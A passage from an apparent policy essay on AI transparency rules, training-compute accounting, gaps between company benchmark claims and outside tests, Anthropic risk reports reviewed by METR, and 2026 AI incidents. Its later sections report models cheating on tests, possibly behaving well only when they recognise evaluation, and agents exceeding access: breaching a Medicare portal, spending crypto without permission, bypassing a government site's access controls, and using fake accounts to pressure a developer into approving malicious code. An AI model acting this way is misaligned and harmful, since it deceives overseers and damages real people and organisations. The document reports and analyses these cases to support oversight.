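The low penalty makes the weak checks matter more. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue would gain $5 million from a misleading safety claim. Under Avenhaus's rule, the chance of detection needed to deter the company would be above 83% with California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, but only about 2% with an EU fine of $300 million. A scandal would cost the company more than the fine alone, which lowers both figures, but deterrence in California still depends much more on detection.

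The main defence of the law is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people unprotected. They propose letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies would then verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

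This defence is a persuasive reason to require reports first, but SB 53 contains little of the verification that the defence describes. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the law protects some whistleblowers, but it gives nobody a right to test a model or inspect training logs. The whistleblower protection covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents, which may exclude an engineer who only keeps compute records. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a violation.

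Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They therefore disagree with the law's critics partly about timing. Both sides draw on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and which introduced the "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary.

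The Carnegie writers know the system well, but some now have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the work on the California report, has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and is subject to it. Michael Chen has joined the state office that receives the confidential reports.

From January 2027, that office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

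## Training compute: how it is counted and how much of it is reported

A developer needs to know its training compute to tell whether a law such as SB 53 applies to it, but no meter in the data centre shows the total. Developers and outsiders usually calculate it, either from the size of the model and its data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Some software tools record what chips do, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from about 2022, concludes that none of those tested could properly count a full training run. Those tools may have improved since.

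### Calculating from the model and its data

A language model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how changing each parameter would improve the prediction, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

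training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the earlier examples. If the developer trained on the data twice, it would have to count every token twice.

Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. For these models, the formula for training compute should count only the active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Their number may be far below the total.

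### Calculating from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a large public database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations that would take 20,000 chips 17 days at full speed would take them about 43 days at 40% utilisation.

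Outsiders often have to guess some of these inputs. OpenAI said only that training an early image model had taken roughly 2,500 chip-days on one type of chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format and a utilisation of 30% to estimate the total at 8.1 × 10^21 operations. The format matters because a chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, at some loss of precision. For a medical model called MedBERT, Epoch AI knew that one chip had run for one week but not which format it used, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

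Because utilisation is hard to guess, Epoch AI recommends counting training compute from the model and its data where possible, and using both methods as a check. For the few models where it could use both, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### A worked check: DeepSeek-V3

Few developers of large models publish enough for an outsider to use both methods. In its technical report on a model called V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) gave the number of active parameters (37 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens), and the chip time for the main stage of training (2.664 million chip-hours). The first two figures give the compute:

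6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by the 9.6 billion seconds in 2.664 million hours gives an average of about 343 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second. The chips therefore ran at about 35% of peak, well within the normal range.

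However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was about 17%. That is low, but DeepSeek was trying 8-bit training at this scale for the first time and still did some of the work in more precise formats.

The report's other numbers are also consistent with one another. It gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would take 54 days to do this, and the company says it took less than two months.

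A check like this can expose a large mistake, such as putting V3's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula. That would give 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times too many and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. To do that much work in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak, which is impossible.

The check is much less likely to catch a moderate error. At utilisations between 30% and 50%, the same training run would take from 1.8 to 3.1 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek could have reported any number in that range without looking unusual. An uncertainty of that size in the plutonium plant's accounts would be about 200 kg a year, or 25 significant quantities. Unless a model is close to a legal threshold, its compute figure needs much less precision than plutonium accounts do, because the main thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

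False figures could also pass this check if they were consistent with each other, as they could in the plutonium plant's books. If DeepSeek had halved both the token count and the hours it reported, the calculated utilisation would still have been 35%. An outsider can confirm the number of parameters, because DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download, but has to take the company's word for the tokens and the hours.

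DeepSeek also had a reason to prefer a low figure. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours, including later stages of training, and priced them at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. Much of the attention V3 received was for performing so well at such a low cost. This incentive is a reason to want more than a consistency check, though it is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

### What the DeepSeek figures leave out

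The $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments with different designs and data. Those experiments might have used a tenth as much compute as the final run or several times as much, and readers can't tell from the published figures.

In the last stage of training, DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering, to improve V3's reasoning. The published table lists 5,000 chip-hours for this stage, less than 0.2% of the total, and has no separate line for training the R1 model or generating its answers. The total may therefore omit some of the computing that contributed to V3.

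A reported total can also leave out failed runs. DeepSeek says that training was stable and that it never had to restart from an earlier version of the model. If another company abandoned a run after a month and published only the hours of the successful one, its numbers would pass the same check. An outsider would need the data centre's records to notice the missing month.

DeepSeek stated what it was counting, so none of these omissions makes its figure false. In the terms used for nuclear declarations, the figure may be correct, but whether it is complete depends on what a developer ought to count.

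### Why honest figures can differ

Suppose the developer of the 250-billion-parameter model wants to report its compute honestly. The main run took 3 × 10^25 operations, but the developer also did several other kinds of work:

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 20 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Training on 4 trillion tokens of the model's own answers | 0.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
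| Generating 10 trillion tokens of answers to choose from | 0.5 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Having a larger model write 3 trillion tokens of the training text | 0.6 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 3.0 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |

The second and third rows describe reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating an answer takes only two operations per parameter for each token, because the computer doesn't work backwards through the model. But a model may generate far more text than it trains on, and the developer might count generation as use of the model rather than training. An outsider who knows only the size of the original dataset can't calculate how much text the model generated or how much of that text it trained on.

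Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, raises a similar question. The table counts the compute used to write the text but not the compute used to train the larger model that wrote it. If that model had a trillion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training would add 1.2 × 10^26 operations, four times the main run. The EU's guidelines require developers to count a larger model's compute when they derive a smaller model from it, but it is less clear what they should count when the larger model wrote only 15% of the training text.

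Experiments may be the largest item. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes cost figures from two companies that show how much the share can vary. IBM estimated that its Granite model cost $10 million, with only $2 million spent on the final run of the main training stage. The rest paid for processing data, searching for good settings, and later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put the cost of its model at $7–8 million and attributed about $1.5 million of that to research. If both companies reported only the final run, IBM would leave out about four-fifths of its spending and Writer about a fifth.

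Epoch AI recommends leaving trial runs out of a model's training compute, partly because developers seldom report them. This makes sense for comparing finished models, but less so for a government that wants to know how much compute a company devotes to AI research. For that purpose, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audited reports on how a company uses all its compute.

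Even the unit is open to interpretation. A chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, which most people count as two operations but some count as one. A developer that counted it as one would report its main run as 1.5 × 10^25. Honest figures for the same model could therefore range from 1.5 × 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^25, a factor of about five, even excluding the larger model's training. A company that counted 6 × 10^25 operations this way would think it was below California's threshold of 10^26, when the usual convention would put it above.

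The reported total also depends on how a developer treats number formats. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. A developer that counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation, on the grounds that it takes half as long, would report half as many operations for the 8-bit part of the training.

It isn't always clear what counts as one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that a developer can make several models from the same base, each with a little extra training. If every model's report includes all the compute used to train the base, the total counts that compute several times. If only one report includes it, the others far understate the compute behind their models.

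Descriptions of the main public database also differ slightly in how they treat fine-tuning. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on the database, describes the compute figure as the total for the original training and later fine-tuning. Epoch AI's documentation says the database records fine-tuning in a separate column.

A standard form with a line for each kind of work would remove most of these ambiguities. The form for civil plutonium has four lines, which readers can add up in whatever way suits their question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for shared compute-accounting tools and for cloud providers to report their customers' usage in a common format. A standard form would give outsiders a definition they could use to identify mistakes, though it wouldn't prevent them, as the missing 640 kg at Genkai showed.

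### Most companies publish no figure

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has rated AI companies on how much they disclose. Researchers at Stanford and several other American universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Nine of these concern computing, including the compute used for the final training run, the total when research is included, the hardware, the duration, and the energy used.

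For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted a report on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and each company could then challenge its result.

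The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024, but the two averages measure different things. The researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and added 55 new ones. They also scored a different group of companies, including four for the first time. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14.

Other evidence of a decline doesn't depend on the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also stopped reporting its training compute after showing that it could, as China did with its plutonium. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but it gave no compute figure for the model scored in 2025.

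Computing was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least:

| Company | Share of the nine compute indicators met |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. The four companies that scored 11% earned their single point by naming who supplied their computing power, which is easy for a company that owns its data centres. DeepSeek scored fairly well without stating a total because it described its hardware and how long training took.

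IBM's overall score of 95 was the highest in the index's history and shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM and Writer had less to lose from disclosure than the leading developers. Both sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know what they are buying, and competitors can learn little from a $10 million model about how to build one that costs a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

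To check whether they had overlooked any disclosures, the researchers had an AI agent search for the same information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. But in the group of indicators that covers data and computing, it never found more than one additional item per company, so the low compute scores probably reflect a lack of disclosure.

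A company earns points on the index for disclosing figures, but the researchers don't audit them, so a high score doesn't prove that the figures are accurate. A company can also earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

### Outside estimates

When a company doesn't report its compute, most people rely on an estimate from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. In December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 of them as "notable", for example because they set a new record or had a very large number of users. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and most of the available figures are estimates.

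The gaps in reporting are worst for the leading models, which are the ones people most want to know about. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at the leading model at each point in recent years and found no compute figure that came directly from a developer. For almost all of the past year's leading models, there wasn't even a rough estimate. In an earlier short notice, *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI complained that researchers, too, often fail to report compute and asked them to do so routinely.

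The quality of the estimates varies widely. Our World in Data explains the three grades of confidence that Epoch AI uses, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column applies each range to an estimate of 3 × 10^25:

| Grade | Possible error | Typical evidence | What 3 × 10^25 could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Technical details from the developer | 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
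| Likely | Factor of 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, or the size of a data centre | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar abilities | 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) warns that estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 therefore can't show whether a model is below the EU's threshold or far above California's. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a 30-fold error equals more than two years of growth.

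The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026. That is roughly 1,600 times the figure AI21 Labs published in 2024. Many of the newest leading models have no figure, so one of them may well have used more.

When Epoch AI has little other information about a model, it estimates training compute from the model's test scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, then estimates from the curve how much compute the model would have needed to get its scores. Epoch AI relied partly on this method in an early count that identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Image and video models have no standard tests, so it had to examine those individually.

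This approach assumes that the unknown developer's methods are about as efficient as everyone else's. If a company had trained an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the estimate would be ten times too high. This is a serious drawback because one of the main reasons for wanting the figures is to learn how efficient the methods have become. Ritchie argues that AI progress could face limits fairly soon if it comes mostly from more compute, since chip factories and power stations take years to build, but that it could continue much faster if it comes mostly from better methods. An estimate that assumes a level of efficiency can't help determine which of these is driving progress. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how compute relates to test scores.

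### Why the leading companies stay silent

The companies could end much of this uncertainty immediately because, as Bachler points out, they already have the numbers and would not need to build an elaborate reporting system. Bachler's article also quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both said in September 2026 that they wanted the public to know more about AI.

Competition is the most likely reason companies don't disclose training compute. A rival that knew how much compute a model took and how well it did on tests could work out how efficient its developer's methods were. The rival might learn that an approach needing much less compute exists, which is useful to know even without the details. This concern is reasonable for a new model but weakens as the model ages, and it doesn't explain why companies rarely publish figures for models they have already replaced.

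Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume the worst about a company that kept quiet, but it is hard to say what the worst would be for training compute. A high figure may impress investors and worry regulators, while a low one may suggest either good engineering or a weak model. A developer therefore loses very little by not reporting its compute. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about several of the subjects on which they disclose least, and they suggest considering whether governments should intervene.

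### Whether the published figures are accurate

There is very little evidence on how accurate published compute figures are. The best test would be for an outsider to compare a figure with the developer's own records, such as data-centre logs. There seems to be no public example of such a check for a leading model, or of a developer correcting a published figure after someone else found a mistake.

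DeepSeek's figures have had some outside scrutiny. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to estimate that training V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth less than the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The paper estimated the amount of training text with a common rule of thumb instead of using DeepSeek's token count, but it relied on DeepSeek's description of the model and on an assumption about how fast the chips ran. The calculation shows that a run like the one DeepSeek described should take about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported, but it doesn't rule out other runs.

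The agreement between Epoch AI's two methods is weaker evidence than it may appear. A factor of 1.7 is a good result for a rough calculation, but the inputs to both methods usually came from the same developer. The comparison also covers only models whose developers published enough information for both methods, and a company that wanted to mislead people about its compute would probably not be among them.

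Estimates from test scores don't provide an independent check either, because Epoch AI bases its curves on the compute of models whose developers published it or gave enough detail to calculate it. If several of those figures were too low, the estimates for other models would be too low as well. Epoch AI tests the curves by setting some results aside and seeing whether the curves still give sensible values, but this would not reveal the error.

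Omissions are therefore much easier to find from public evidence than errors. Anyone can count the companies that publish nothing, as the index does each year, but finding a mistake requires a published figure and a second source to check it against. Outsiders had both in the case of Japan's missing plutonium. For the leading AI models, they usually have neither a figure from the developer nor a good independent measurement.

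Regulators may be better able to check compute figures. The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for its figure and supporting documents, and Ritchie notes that companies have to track their compute for regulatory reporting. But the figures given to regulators are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with a company's other statements. No regulator has published a count of how many were wrong.

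## Capabilities and incidents: company reports compared with outside findings

Outsiders have checked companies' reports on capabilities far more than their reports on compute, because anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do, but an outsider can't repeat the training run behind a compute figure. Outsiders can also check some incident reports, because an AI system that breaks into someone else's computers may leave traces there.

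### System cards that came late or not at all

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to rely on it. In 2025 several well-known products appeared without one:

| Product | Release | System card or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
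| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate system card. The White House commitments allowed both arguments, because they let each company decide which models were significant enough to report on. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. xAI had less of an excuse with Grok 4, which it had promoted as the most intelligent model in the world.

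Since January 2026, California has required a transparency report by the day a model is released, so a six-week delay would now break the law if the model exceeded the state's compute threshold.

A card published on time can also leave out what readers most need. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the leading developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Customers want a capable model, so a high capability score works as advertising, while few customers would notice a missing safety score.

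### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades 16 companies on public evidence that they did what they promised, using a detailed scoring sheet based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

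The researchers gave points for public evidence, so a zero doesn't mean that a company's weights are easy to steal. The company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Public evidence shows whether a company kept a promise to publish something, but for a promise to secure something, it shows only whether outsiders can confirm that the company kept it.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework in March 2025, about a month after the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by then, four of them after the summit. The 12 included xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

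*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria cover much more than the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The scores suggest, though, that a company could keep the promise with a fairly thin document.

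### Benchmark scores that outsiders could not match

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance, since random variation in a score on a test of a few hundred problems is two or three percentage points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer. The two organizations had also used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. OpenAI's own chart in December included a lower result for o3, close to Epoch AI's figure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on another benchmark, later said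 that the released o3 was a different model, adjusted for use in products.

Both scores were therefore probably right for what each organisation tested. OpenAI's announcement misled people mainly because they took the headline figure to describe the product they would be able to use. OpenAI had also funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose either fact until the day of the o3 announcement. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did train on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

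Meta's conduct is harder to excuse. In April 2025 it released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rating, which put Maverick in second place, belonged to a version that Meta had tuned to win such votes and did not release. LMArena later ranked the version people could download 32nd. Meta's announcement had called the tested model an "experimental chat version", so an attentive reader had a warning. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

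*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Readers who didn't know about the other 26 versions would be misled even if every number the company published was accurate.

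One way to tell a difference in settings from a false statement is to ask whether the same test, on the same model with the same settings, would produce the same score. By this standard, neither case is clearly a false statement, though o3's December version was never made available to try. The evidence against Meta grew stronger in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, who had recently left as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

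### Why capability is harder to declare than compute

Training compute has a single true value once everyone agrees what to count, but a model's capability varies with the conditions of the test.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a model's test result. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. A developer could honestly report either figure. The 10% figure is more relevant to a customer who needs a reliable assistant, and the 65% figure to an official worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

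Test results also depend on how refusals are scored. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's method gives 70%, counting refusals as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 57%. OpenAI's choice is sensible for safety because it errs towards overstating a dangerous ability, and OpenAI disclosed it in the system card. But a regulator comparing that 70% with another company's 40% could easily conclude that the models differed, even if only the scoring differed. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of such choices and have companies explain what they decided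 on each.

Models can also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Without that review, METR could have mistaken some of the cheating for skill. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, could work on software tasks by itself, but could not produce a figure.

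A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas the mass of plutonium does not change when an inspector is present. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three tests in four, testers will see it misbehave in only 5% of tests. They would get the same result if the developer had trained the model better and it misbehaved in only 5% of all situations, real or test.

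The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Anthropic have had almost this same disagreement. In the institute's tests, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

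Newer Claude models behaved better when testers tried similar scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models recognised the test. More runs of the same kind would narrow the estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, which 43 runs put between about 11% and 35%. They would not settle the disagreement, because a model that recognises a test in one run may well recognise it in later runs too.

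Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic goes further in its risk reports than in its system cards. It argues from tests, staff surveys and its own safeguards that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is below some level. It published risk reports in February and August 2026. METR has reviewed parts of both, which makes their claims the most closely checked of this kind.

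The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a survey that small. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it to agree.

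METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the review had some effect. The error looks careless. Readers of the summary could not have found it because they couldn't see the individual answers.

The August report covered models up to mid-July 2026 and rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) as "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again tended to agree, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led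 them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Leaving the examples out of the public version therefore made the company look better. Anthropic may have had security reasons for doing so, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it, but readers of the public version could not account for the missing examples.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, notes that Anthropic also used its risk report to correct its earlier assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. During that time, it had unknowingly based its statements about those safeguards on a mistake. South Korea's government was similarly unaware when its scientists hid the laser experiments,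 but nobody seems to have hidden the gap at Anthropic.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest difference between a public statement and the private evidence is about the speed of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI systems greatly accelerating AI research, because this could lead to more dangerous models before anyone is ready for them.

The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated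 from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was arguably correct, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could just as easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

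METR also made its own estimate after eleven weeks of work at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

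| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is still below two. The comparison is rough, because METR measured against a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI, while Anthropic compared with research done without it. But the comparison means METR's criticism is stronger as a complaint about how Anthropic presented its estimate than as proof that the estimate was wrong.

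An outsider who looked only at released models might have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when models Anthropic used internally are included. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models.

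METR acknowledges a weakness in its check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving models and making them safe. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, so the public learned nothing about compute from the closest outside review to date.

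The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the missing evidence, and White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. It refused to give the committee the unredacted text, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The answer is candid, and the concern about helping competitors is serious because AI development may already be moving too fast. But that concern would be a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to a government in confidence.

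### Incidents: who found out, and when

In 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems during training and testing. The table lists some of the incidents that became public:

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system | January | September, after Anthropic found it in August |
| An OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system | June | The Australian government learned in September |
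| An OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | October, after OpenAI found it in September |
| OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face | July | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the UK institute's test | July | August, from the institute |

OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. The four newest all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four "critical". In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its notes from before the download contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. OpenAI's account did not name the website,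 which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the account with the website's records.

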